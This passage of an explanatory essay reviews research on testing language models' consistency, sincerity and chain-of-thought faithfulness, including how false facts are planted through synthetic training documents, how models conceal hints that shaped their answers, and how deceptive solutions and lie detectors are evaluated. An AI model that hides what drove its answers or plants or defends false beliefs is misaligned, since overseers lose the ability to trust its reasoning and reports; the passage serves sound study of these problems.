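C3 = 1 − D,

where D is the distance between the distributions, scaled to run from 0 to 1. They then tested whether correct answers had higher scores than wrong ones. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, averaged over 16 models. A score with no value would give 0.5.

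| Questions | C3 | Agreement when repeating the question | Agreement across paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Long factual texts | 0.873 | 0.858 | 0.828 | 0.496 |
| Programming | 0.847 | 0.812 | 0.778 | 0.528 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
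| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

The models' statements of confidence were almost useless. Repeating the question in identical words gave most of the information, and the irrelevant sentences improved on it by only 0.015 to 0.079. The extra test is useful but not essential for an examiner who has already asked each question 20 times.

As defined, C3 can also give a perfect score to a model that has no settled answer. Suppose a model answers "A" half the time and "B" half the time, both with and without the added sentence. The two distributions are identical, so the distance between them is zero. An examiner should therefore look at how much the answers vary within each condition as well as at the difference between conditions.

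None of the scores worked well on high-school statistics. Wu and colleagues sorted questions by whether the models' accuracy and stability were above or below the median, and found a large cluster of statistics questions with low accuracy but stable answers. They call these questions "biased" and suspect that the models share common misconceptions about them. Students also make stable mistakes in statistics, such as thinking tails is more likely after a run of heads. Irrelevant sentences can't expose such a mistake, because nothing in them conflicts with it.

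### Removing contradictions automatically

If contradictions come from false answers, removing them might make a model more accurate. In *Language Models with Rationality*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2023) built REFLEX to remove contradictions when a model answers multiple-choice questions. For each possible answer, REFLEX prompts the model for reasons that would make the answer true, then for reasons behind those reasons. It also prompts the model to judge whether each statement is true and whether each reason supports its conclusion. This produces a network of statements and implications, with over 350 statements per question on average.

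A solver then looks for the cheapest way to remove the conflicts. Changing an answer from true to false, or the reverse, costs as much as the model's confidence in it, and breaking an implication costs as much as the model's confidence in that implication. The solver minimizes

total cost = cost of changed answers + cost of broken implications.

One of their cases has three statements about river deltas. The confidences here are invented, to show how the calculation works:

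| Statement | Model's answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A river delta is a kind of water reservoir | True | 0.90 |
| A water reservoir could always provide fresh water | True | 0.85 |
| River deltas are reservoirs that could always provide fresh water | False | 0.60 |

Suppose the model is also 0.95 confident that the first two statements imply the third, so its three answers conflict. Changing the answer about fresh water from deltas carries a penalty of 0.60, which is less than the penalty for changing either of the others or breaking the implication, so the solver changes it to "true". The answers are now consistent, but the solver has discarded the only correct one. Kassner and colleagues report that this happened in the real case, because the model was so confident in the two false statements.

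If the model had been only 0.50 confident that reservoirs always provide fresh water, the solver would have changed that answer and kept the correct one. Similarly, on a question about which object floats, the model correctly denied that a glass marble would float, and the solver kept this answer by changing a false one in which the model was less confident.

The overall results show a gap between consistency and accuracy. Consistency here means the share of applicable implications that the answers obey.

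| Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank (339) | 87.0% | 96.1% | 79.4% | 79.9% |
| OBQA (500) | 88.2% | 95.9% | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| QuaRTz (784) | 85.7% | 96.6% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

The system gave about two more correct answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz. Kassner and colleagues aimed to improve consistency without harming accuracy, and they succeeded. But removing most of the remaining contradictions barely improved accuracy. They used an 11-billion-parameter model from before ChatGPT, so a stronger model with fewer confident mistakes might gain more accuracy.

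The solver also left the model unchanged. It edited only a record of the model's answers, so the same questions in a new conversation would produce the same contradictions.

### What the theory of coherence proves

Some training methods do improve accuracy by making a model's answers fit together, without anyone telling it which answers are right. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, try to explain why. By coherence they mean how probable a whole set of answers is when the model predicts each one from those before it:

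χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁ … aₙ₋₁).

The total is never above zero, and a set of answers is more coherent the closer it is to zero.

They illustrate this with invented figures for the sauces people have with burgers and with fries. Mustard is more popular than mayonnaise with burgers, and ketchup is more popular than mayonnaise with fries, but people who choose mayonnaise for one always choose it for the other. Mayonnaise with both has a probability of 0.3 and a coherence of −1.74, while mustard with burgers and ketchup with fries has a probability of 0.175 and a coherence of −2.51. The second combination scores lower even though it isn't contradictory, so this kind of coherence requires more than logical consistency.

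One of their theorems limits how misleading a test on known answers can be. Suppose someone has checked N randomly chosen answers against the truth. With probability 1 − δ, the accuracy on those N differs from the accuracy on all the questions by at most

√[(−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N].

With 1,000 checked answers and δ = 0.05, a set of answers with a coherence of −20 has a margin of about 15 percentage points. A coherence of −200 gives a margin of 45 points, which is too wide to be much use. Both guarantees rely on answers that someone has already checked, so coherence helps to extend information about the truth but doesn't replace it.

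Qiu and colleagues' main theorem shows that the accuracy guarantee is best when the probabilities come from the model closest to whatever process generates the correct answers. They argue that in practice this is a model trained on as much text as possible. They acknowledge that the guarantee is a lower limit on accuracy in very unlucky cases, and that another method could do better in typical ones. They also assume that the order of the answers doesn't affect their total probability, which is only approximately true for language models. They conjecture that coherence alone works as well as coherence combined with checked answers, but support this only with an informal argument.

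Their experiments suggest that the method can help. They gave a small Llama model 100 school mathematics problems and had it repeatedly revise some of its answers while showing it others. In the best version, average accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent after 40 rounds. On problems left out of the process, it rose from roughly 30 to 40 per cent. They also warn that too much optimization can make answers unnatural or less accurate.

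One objection is that a conspiracy theory can be coherent too. Qiu and colleagues reply that the model has learned a great deal from its training text, so a theory that contradicts this knowledge will have low coherence. They leave open whether the knowledge is enough to determine a single best set of answers. Their reply is reasonable for a false theory that few people have written about, but it fails if the training text supports the falsehood, which researchers can arrange.

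### Planting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught language models 24 false facts, one at a time, and tested how well each one held up. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a detailed account of a world where it was true, with background information and consequences. They then compared three ways of planting it in Llama 3.3 70B:

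- Prompting: they had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one.
- Direct editing: they changed selected connection strengths in the network to replace the true association with the false one.
- Training on synthetic documents: they had a model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that supported the false account, and trained Llama on these mixed with ordinary web pages.

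Some test questions never mentioned the planted fact. For the cake example, the model had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Prompted and document-trained models both used most of the false facts in such tasks, but edited models generally didn't.

Slocum and colleagues then told each model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that contained the planted fact, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue with the model for four turns, pointing out contradictions. The prompted models often abandoned the false facts, and the edited models did badly throughout. The document-trained models mostly kept the false facts. In the debates, they often tried to persuade Claude that it was mistaken, and cited details from the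 invented account.

More reasoning didn't help much either. The researchers planted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens while checking for contradictions with its other knowledge. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently reduced the model's acceptance of the false facts. In one case, its reasoning noted that people commonly recommend 350°F for cakes and considered both temperatures, but the model still chose 450°F.

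The exceptions were claims that clash with basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity in which the force falls with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The document-trained model used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An examiner who gave the model both tasks in separate conversations would find a contradiction. Questioning may expose a planted falsehood if it conflicts with enough of the model's existing knowledge.

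The variety of the training documents also mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many kinds there were. Greater variety made little difference to how the model answered direct questions about the false fact, but the model applied the fact to related subjects much more often. Training also worked better when the documents agreed closely with the invented account, while making them look more realistic mattered much less. The training in effect removed the independent mistakes that cross-examination depends on, because many of the model's answers now came from the same false account.

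This shows that coherence is not a general test of truth. Training on the documents changes the probabilities from which coherence is calculated, so the false answer about cakes now fits well with the model's other answers about baking. A model judged the replies, and the researchers discarded ambiguous ones, so the exact rates could differ somewhat with human judges. But the document-trained models kept most of the planted facts under all three kinds of challenge, which would be hard to explain by the judge's mistakes alone.

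### Playing a part

When the document-trained model recommends 450°F for a cake, it is wrong but not lying, because it relies on the same false claim when it writes oven software or estimates a maintenance budget. Lying means asserting something you don't believe, so showing that an answer is false doesn't show that it is insincere.

Slocum and colleagues also tested a model with such a gap. They told it to pretend that the false facts were true, and it did well on ordinary questions. When they also told it to scrutinise its reasoning, it accepted the false facts less often. The same instruction changed the document-trained models much less, which suggests that they weren't just pretending.

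Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied similar tests to models playing historical characters. Charles Darwin, for instance, would have accepted that a substance called the luminiferous aether transmits light, which is now known to be false. For each of 15 characters, the researchers wrote 120 such claims. They tested each claim in two ways:

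- Challenge: they put the claim in the model's mouth, then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They recorded whether the model defended it.
- Use: they asked a different question whose answer depended on the claim, and recorded whether the model reasoned from it.

The results depended heavily on how they had trained the model:

| Training | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
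| 300 questions and answers in character, Llama 3.3 70B | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training, Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Character training, Qwen3 8B | 41.6% | 53.8% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

For character training, they wrote a short description of the character's voice and worldview, trained the model to prefer answers that fitted this description, and then trained the model on descriptions of itself as that character. In emergent misalignment, a model becomes broadly harmful after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. The emergent misalignment row in the table covers different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

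The Llama model trained on 300 questions and answers identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, but defended only about one in seven of the character's false claims. Asking only who it was would have made the role look complete. The low rate of defending claims doesn't prove that the model was aware of playing a part, because a model may concede a claim it does rely on when a user objects. The question about use is better evidence because it doesn't include an objection.

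Even a high rate of use can be misleading, because the models trained on characters still had instructions to play them during these tests. A model that answers questions about light as if the aether exists may just be playing Darwin well. The examiner could check this by removing the instructions and setting a task with no character in it, such as writing a program to simulate light travelling through space. If the program includes the aether, the claim is affecting the model's work even when it isn't asked to play Darwin.

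### A hard question and an easier one

Another test for insincerity compares a hard question with an easier one that depends on the same fact. Suppose a journey takes six buses, and the timetable lists the fourth as not running today. The examiner asks whether the traveller can make the journey by bus today, and the model says yes. In a separate conversation, the examiner asks whether the fourth bus is running, and the model says no. If the model also accepts that there is no other route by bus, it has contradicted itself.

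It is tempting to conclude that the model knew that the journey was impossible and said otherwise. But it may simply have missed the note while checking six buses. Suppose it misses the note 25 per cent of the time on the hard question and 5 per cent of the time on the easy one. If these mistakes are independent, the answers will conflict in

0.25 × 0.95 ≈ 24 per cent

of cases without any insincerity. The easy question shows only that the model can find the fact when asked directly, and not that it used the fact when it answered the hard one.

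The examiner can test this explanation by varying the difficulty. If the model is making honest mistakes, it should make fewer with two buses than with six. The examiner should also reword the hard question to ask whether the journey is impossible, because a model that tends to say yes will then reach the opposite conclusion. If the model says the journey is possible under either wording, it favours that conclusion. This could still be an honest bias, since most journeys in timetables are possible.

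A stronger test would give the model a reason to mislead. The examiner could add an instruction to sell as many bus tickets as possible, and in other conversations an instruction of the same length about something irrelevant, such as the format of the reply. Suppose the answers conflict with each other in 24 per cent of cases under the irrelevant instruction and 60 per cent under the sales instruction. The timetable is equally hard to read either way, so difficulty alone can't explain the extra 36 percentage points. But the sales instruction may have made the model less careful about cancellations rather than led it to hide one it had noticed, and the answers alone may not show which happened.

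### How would anyone know that a model had lied?

To test any lie detector, researchers need correctly labelled examples of lies and honest answers. They can label an answer false by checking the facts, but to label it a lie, they also need to know what the model believed at the time, which is what the detector is supposed to find out.

One solution is to tell the model to give a false answer. Cohen and colleagues did this as an extra test of their examiner. It rejected between 87 and 99 per cent of the false claims that ChatGPT had produced on request, depending on the question set, compared with 76 to 84 per cent of its ordinary mistakes. The higher rates make sense if ChatGPT's other answers were still mostly true. But nobody had told ChatGPT to keep up the false claim during the questioning, so the test is weak evidence about a model that is trying to maintain a lie.

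Qiu and colleagues used a similar method with mathematics. They had GPT-5 write both honest and "incorrect but convincing" solutions to some problems, then scored them with a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately, but seeing related solutions together raised the probabilities of the honest ones more. The researchers suggest that a deceptive solution has to leave out true statements that would expose it, and so fits less well with other work on the same topic.

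The result is encouraging because the small model could compare solutions it probably couldn't have checked on its own. Qiu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method would work on deception that arises without instructions, or on a model trained to avoid detection. They also argue that giving answers that are plausible together across many related questions is equivalent to being truthful. The document-trained models are evidence against this, since their false answers about cakes also fit together across many questions.

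Following an instruction to write something false may also differ from lying. A person who writes a convincing but invalid proof for a teacher's worksheet isn't deceiving the teacher. A detector that recognises such answers from a model may be responding to signs that the model is following this kind of instruction.

A better test would separate truth from sincerity. The cake example has four possible cases:

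| Temperature the model relies on | Temperature it states | Is the answer true? | Is it sincere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350°F | 350°F | Yes | Yes |
| 350°F | 450°F | No | No |
| 450°F, after training on the false documents | 450°F | No | Yes |
| 450°F, after training on the false documents | 350°F | Yes | No |

If a test includes only honest statements that are true and lies that are false, a detector could get a perfect score just by recognising false statements. Adding honest mistakes and lies that happen to be true would reveal this, because the detector would flag the mistakes and miss the lies. Researchers could create all four cases by combining planted facts with instructions to mislead.

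Researchers who plant a false belief in a model would still have to show that the model holds it. Slocum and colleagues' model used the false law of gravity in one kind of task and rejected it in another, so it is unclear which law it believed. Researchers can check by asking many varied questions, but then their labels for what the model believes depend on the same kind of evidence as the questioning they are supposed to test. Activation probes can't simply supply the labels either. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to how likely a statement is to appear in text rather than to whether the model believes it.

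Wrong labels can also make a worse lie detector score higher. If 20 per cent of the answers labelled as lies are honest mistakes, a perfect lie detector would flag only 80 per cent of the labelled lies, while a detector that flags every false statement would flag all of them.

### When a model learns to be consistent

A well-prepared false account can be consistent. Any false claim that could have been true is consistent with everything else that would be true if it were. If a model has worked out those consequences in advance, or learned them from thousands of documents, an examiner who asks only about the account may never find a contradiction. The examiner has to check the account against outside evidence, such as a measurement or a record that the model didn't produce.

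Training a model to be consistent can accidentally create the same difficulty. Suppose a model gives conflicting answers to 30 out of 100 pairs of questions, with one right and one wrong answer in each conflicting pair. A developer rewards the model whenever its answers agree. The model can earn the reward either by correcting the wrong answer or by changing the right one to match it. If it does each half the time, 15 of the pairs end up entirely right and 15 entirely wrong. Those 30 pairs still contain 30 wrong answers, but none of them now shows up as a contradiction.

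The training would work better if the model were usually more confident in its right answers, as many of the C3 results suggest. It would work less well on questions like those about statistics, where the mistakes are stable. One of Luo and colleagues' methods for training a model to play twenty questions likewise greatly reduced its contradictions but did little to make its secret choice more stable.

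Developers can guard against this by measuring accuracy separately from consistency, against answers they have checked independently. They could also leave some kinds of questions out of training and use them only for testing. If contradictions become rare on the kinds of questions used in training but stay common on the others, the model has mostly learned to avoid them on the kinds it was rewarded for.

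## What do the answers show about the computation inside the model?

Suppose an examiner asks a language model which state Dallas is in, what the capital of Texas is, and what the capital of the state containing Dallas is, and the model answers Texas, Austin and Austin. It may have worked out the third answer from the first two facts, or memorised it separately because the same question appeared in its training text. The answers are the same either way, so they don't show which happened. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one explanation.

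### Same answers, different methods

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers settled the Dallas question for Claude 3.5 Haiku by examining its internal features. They found features for "Dallas is in Texas" and for "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. An answer memorised as a separate fact would not have changed in that way, so the model was using the intermediate step.

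An examiner who can't look inside a model can still gather evidence against memorisation by asking it new questions. For example, there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. A model that had memorised the sums of 99 per cent of them, and failed on the rest, would have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of getting all of 1,000 randomly chosen sums right (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰).

But passing that test doesn't show which general method the model uses, and there are several:

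- Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, according to Anthropic. One path estimates the rough size of the answer and another works out its last digit.
- Three mid-sized models store numbers in the shape of a helix, as Kantamneni and Tegmark report in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. The two researchers propose that the models add by manipulating these helices.
- Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a network to add whole numbers by a method that they could verify completely.

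Some methods give different answers to carefully chosen questions. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) found that language models look only one digit ahead when adding, and make mistakes when a carry starts further along. In 147 + 255 = 402, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, so the first digit is 4 only if the units produce a carry. A model that writes the answer from left to right and looks no further than the tens can't determine whether to start with 3 or 4. It can determine the first digit of 147 + 265, because there the tens alone produce the carry. An examiner could compare a model's answers to many sums of both kinds. But no set of questions can distinguish two methods that always give the same answers.

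### What a contradiction rules out

If all of a model's replies about fares came from one stored claim, such as "the bus is cheapest", they would agree however the examiner phrased the question. If they regularly conflict, something else must affect at least some of them, such as the wording, the earlier conversation or random sampling. Repeating each question in identical words shows how much of the conflict sampling can explain. If the remaining conflicts depend on the wording or the context, the replies don't all come from a single stable claim.

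The network may still contain information about fares. It may store the right fare but also tend to agree with the user, or it may store two conflicting claims that different words bring up. The absence of a contradiction is even weaker evidence about what happens inside the model, since a model playing twenty questions can answer consistently while the target it names keeps changing.

A pattern in the contradictions can suggest a cause. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes earlier research on pairs of questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The models had systematic biases towards yes or no, which they then justified in their reasoning. Suppose a model contradicts itself on 100 such pairs, answering yes to both questions in 90 and no to both in 10. If it were just unsure of the sizes, we would expect a more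 even split. The imbalance points to a bias towards yes, even if the model's reasoning mentions only the sizes of X and Y.

### Three kinds of faithful reasoning

People often treat a model's written reasoning as an account of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought treated it this way, including 16 of 42 on medical AI.

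Parekh and Goyal (2026), in *Drop the Act*, separate three questions about written reasoning:

| Kind of faithfulness | What it requires | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | The written premises entail the answer | Check the text by logic |
| Causal | The written steps helped to produce the answer | Change or remove steps, or intervene in the network |
| Temporal | The answer was not already available before the steps | Stop the model partway and demand an answer |

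In the addition example, Claude's explanation is logically faithful but not causally faithful. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method: 6 + 9 is 15, write the 5, carry the 1. Those steps do give 95, but the network used its parallel paths instead. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

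Asking a model for its premises and checking whether its answer follows from them tests only logical faithfulness. So does testing compositional consistency, which means comparing the model's answer to a whole problem with its answers to the parts. Both tests compare the model's statements with each other, and the model could have produced all of these statements after reaching the answer.

To measure temporal faithfulness, Parekh and Goyal interrupt the reasoning after each step and tell the model to answer immediately. The commitment point c is the first step after which this forced answer is correct. If there are T steps in total, the share that comes too late to matter is

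(T − c) / (T − 1).

If there are ten steps and the forced answer is correct after the fourth, the share is 6/9, or 67 per cent. Parekh and Goyal call these later steps "theater".

I think that name is sometimes unfair, because a model that could answer correctly after step four may use steps five to ten to check the answer, and a check that could have changed the answer isn't just for show. On multiple-choice questions, the forced answer may also be right by luck. With four options and five independent guesses, the chance of at least one correct guess is 76 per cent (1 − 0.75⁵). Successive forced answers aren't independent, so the real figure will differ, but a method that takes the first correct answer as the commitment point will sometimes place it too early.

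The amount of late reasoning also varies a lot between tasks. Parekh and Goyal trained an activation probe (a classifier that reads a network's internal activations) to detect these late steps in models of seven and eight billion parameters. In models given ordinary training, the probe flagged 0.6 per cent of reasoning texts on school mathematics and 26.7 per cent on programming. Withholding the reward from flagged texts during training cut the programming figure to 7.6 per cent, while rewarding shorter texts instead raised it to 37.4 per cent. On the final programming test, the model trained without reward for flagged texts solved about 24 of 131 problems, compared with 28 for the model given ordinary training, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

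### Answers available before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues looked for the model's answer in its activations before it had written any reasoning. They used five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about history contains an anachronism. For each model and task, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, the colon in "Let's think step by step:". They then subtracted the average for examples where the model's final answer was "no" from the average for those where it was "yes". The difference is a direction, w, in the space of activations, and an activation probe scores a new example by how closely its activations point along w.

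The second column below gives the chance that a random "yes" example scores higher than a random "no" example, where 0.5 is guessing. For answers that had been correct, the researchers also either replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis or altered it to imply the opposite answer. The last two columns give the share of answers that changed. All ranges are across the five models.

| Task | Answer decoded before the reasoning | Changed when reasoning removed | Changed when reasoning altered |
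|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Acceptable behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausible sports sentences | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

On anachronisms, the models hardly needed their reasoning, but wrong reasoning changed most of their answers, so an answer available at the start is not necessarily final. This is even clearer for the larger Gemma model on sports, where the activation probe predicted the model's answers well (0.96), but removing the reasoning changed 52 per cent of them.

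To find out whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations while the model was writing:

new activation = old activation + α × w,

where a positive α pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This changed more answers than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

The written reasoning then went wrong in several ways. In one example, the original reasoning about a sports sentence was correct, but the steered reasoning contained the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and a conclusion that followed logically from it. In another, the reasoning correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit, but ended with theallegation that "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible, which doesn't follow.

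An examiner could catch the mistake about limes just by reading the reply. To catch the one about Messi, the examiner would need to know the facts or ask about Messi's sport in a new conversation without the steering. Cox and colleagues had the judge check a sample of 200 steered replies twice, and on the first check it found that the conclusion didn't follow in 148. That proportion probably doesn't apply to ordinary replies, because strong steering can make the reasoning incoherent. The judge also gave the same final label on both checks for only 81.5 per cent of the replies.

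There are two further reasons for caution. The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the answer directly instead of changing an earlier decision. The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS-20B, a model trained to reason. Its answers were harder to decode in advance on every task except anachronisms, and steering it had almost no more effect than adding an unrelated vector. Cox and colleagues suggest that such models settle more of their answers while writing.

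Reasoning that comes after an answer can still give the real reason for it. A person who hears that a soldier at Iwo Jima spoke into his iPhone will notice the problem immediately and explain it afterwards. The directions that Cox and colleagues found seem to represent general ideas of this sort, since "impossible" is among the words most closely associated with the direction for anachronisms.

### Should you walk to the car wash?

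*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a single question that produces a persistent mistake. A person wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

Jo asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, the question 210 times, using five different sets of background instructions, with reasoning on and off. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving, the correct answer, 10 times. It gave no clear recommendation 6 times. Reasoning helped only a little, since nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on, but most replies with reasoning still recommended walking. In one, the model considered speed, weather and effort, and briefly raised the possibility that the car was already parked near the car wash, but did not pursue it.

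Jo almost drew the wrong conclusion from replies limited to 1,024 tokens. Reasoning seemed to reduce the mistake considerably, but 31 of the replies had reached the limit before giving an answer. The apparent benefit disappeared when the limit was 4,096 tokens.

An examiner could expose the mistake without knowing when it happened, by asking whether the model accepts these three claims:

- Walking to the car wash is a way to get the car washed.
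- The car can be washed there only if it is there.
- Someone who walks leaves the car at home.

The answers can't all be true, but they don't show whether the model had chosen walking before it started reasoning. To investigate this, Jo used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another network's activations. Given activations from just before the answer appeared in the text, the oracle replied "walk" for 15 of 22 conversations. On unrelated text, such as recipes, only 4 of its 23 clear replies were "walk". It also replied "walk" for five of the six conversations in which the model finally recommended driving, so the model may have favoured walking at first and then corrected its answer.

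The evidence is preliminary, as Jo acknowledges, because it comes from one question, one model and 22 conversations. The signal also didn't become significantly stronger as the answer approached. A better comparison than recipes would be a question about walking and driving where the model always recommends driving, such as one about taking a car to a distant garage. The oracle was also sensitive to wording. When the answer was already appearing in the text, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if Jo named the two options, but in only 2 of 16 if Jo asked, "What answer is this model going to give?"

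### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Researchers can also learn about causes by making controlled changes to the prompt. For the 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, Anthropic researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switches to A far more often than to the other options, the hint is probably causing most of those switches. The researchers then checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning.

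Suppose a model answers D on 100 questions with four options. After a hint for A, it switches to A 30 times, to B twice and to C twice. Judging by the switches to B and C, about two of the switches to A could be ordinary variation, which leaves about 28 that the hint explains. If the model mentions the hint in its reasoning for only 7 of those, a reader will miss the real cause in the other 21. According to Jo's summary, the reasoning models in Anthropic's tests mentioned hints they had used only 25 to 39 per cent of the time.

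This result rules out the possibility that the question affects only the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist makes this point about similar experiments from 2023 in *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. The hint could still affect the answer directly while the reasoning affects it too.

Anthropic's documents for some later models described such tests as uninformative because the models rarely used the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post on work done with Redwood Research's automated research system, disputes this. It reports results from the same kind of tests on thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 series from 2026, all of which still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models were among the most likely to follow them, and they rarely mentioned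 doing so.

All thirty models acknowledged hints more often when the hints led them to a wrong answer than when they led them to a right one, with a median difference of 34 percentage points. Some of this difference comes from the method, which counts a correct hint only on questions that the model first got wrong. The model may get some of those questions right on a second attempt without using the hint. Removing questions that the model ever solved without a hint reduced the difference to 19 points.

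The exact rates depend on which model judges the reasoning. Claude 3 Opus judged much less of the reasoning faithful than Claude Opus 4.8 did in the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. For many of the newest models, the judge also saw only a summary of the reasoning, which could have left out a mention of the hint. Some of Anthropic's original results for DeepSeek-R1 didn't replicate in the post. Still, a judge's mistakes can't explain why a model changes its answer when someone adds a hint.

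### When the model needs the written steps

A hint like "the answer is A" is so simple that a model can use it without writing anything about it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, argued in August 2025 that this makes hint tests a poor guide to more complicated reasoning. If a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps must contain information that the answer depends on.

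METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* tested this with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. The researchers chose mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve and gave them clues to the answers. Easy clues stated the answer, while harder ones required a calculation, such as counting the characters in a phrase and adding 4,002. The problems weren't multiple choice, so a model was very unlikely to get one right by guessing.

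METR distinguished strict faithfulness, which requires the model to state that it used the clue, from a relaxed version that also accepts reasoning that includes every major step. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", and the model writes that it saw in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. The dream story is false, but a reader can see how the model got 23, so the reasoning is faithful only in the relaxed sense.

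Among 21,272 replies involving clues that the models couldn't use without written reasoning, METR found only three where the reasoning may have left out both the clue and the steps. By the strict definition of faithfulness, the models were often unfaithful, even with hard clues. Another model still detected 99.3 per cent of the cases where a clue was used, and correctly identified 96.2 per cent of the replies that hadn't used one.

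At those rates, most flagged replies would be false alarms if the behaviour were rare. If one reply in 100 used a clue, for example, only about one in five flagged replies would be a real case, because 3.8 per cent of the other 99 would also be flagged. METR also had to use an unusual prompt to get the models to rely on the clues, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more. The researchers also tried prompts designed to hide the reasoning, and the results held up against modest attempts.

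How much a model's written steps show about its computation depends on whether it can do the task without them. Claude can add 36 and 59 internally and then describe a method it didn't use. It would have much more trouble doing a long calculation correctly while writing out unrelated steps. An examiner can check whether the model needs its written steps by asking for the answer alone. If accuracy drops sharply, the model probably relied partly on the steps to reach its answer.

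### Testing an explanation by its predictions

An examiner can also test the predictions that an explanation implies. Suppose a model recommends the train and explains that it chose the cheapest option. The examiner asks what it would recommend if the train fare went up by £40, and it answers "the bus". The examiner then describes the journey with the higher fare in a new conversation. If the model still recommends the train, its explanation was wrong or incomplete.

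This is called a counterfactual test. The examiner doesn't have to trust the explanation, because they can check the prediction against the model's actual answer. The examiner should also repeat both questions and, in other conversations, change an irrelevant detail, such as the traveller's name.

A second model can make the prediction instead, after reading the first model's explanation. It should also predict without the explanation, since some answers are easy to predict anyway. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares predictions made before and after reading the explanation, with both people and models as predictors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that explanations helped a second model predict the behaviour of every model tested, and concludes that models have information about themselves that an outside observer can't get.

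Hase and Potts turned the test into a training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). In its main version, it works like this:

1. The model answers a question containing a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and answers the same question without the cue.
2. A second model, the simulator, reads the reasoning from the first answer and predicts the answer without the cue.
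3. If the prediction is right, the reasoning becomes a positive example for training.
4. If it is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to be explicit about whether the cue influenced it, and tries again until the simulator gets the prediction right or the attempts run out.

The method doesn't discourage the model from deferring to professors. It only rewards reasoning that reveals whether the model did.

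Accuracy alone would be a poor measure of success. If cues influence 20 answers out of 100, a simulator that always predicts "no influence" is 80 per cent accurate but finds none of the influenced answers. Hase and Potts therefore use

√(share of influenced answers caught × share of uninfluenced answers cleared),

which is zero for that simulator. Training raised this measure by about 35 points on a scale of 0 to 100. On more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least", the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points.

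The improvement carried over to some cues that weren't in the training, but not to cues that argued against an answer. If the model had learned to notice whatever influences its answers, it should have reported those cues too. It may instead have learned to mention certain kinds of persuasive remark. Hase and Potts also found that larger models weren't more faithful before this training.

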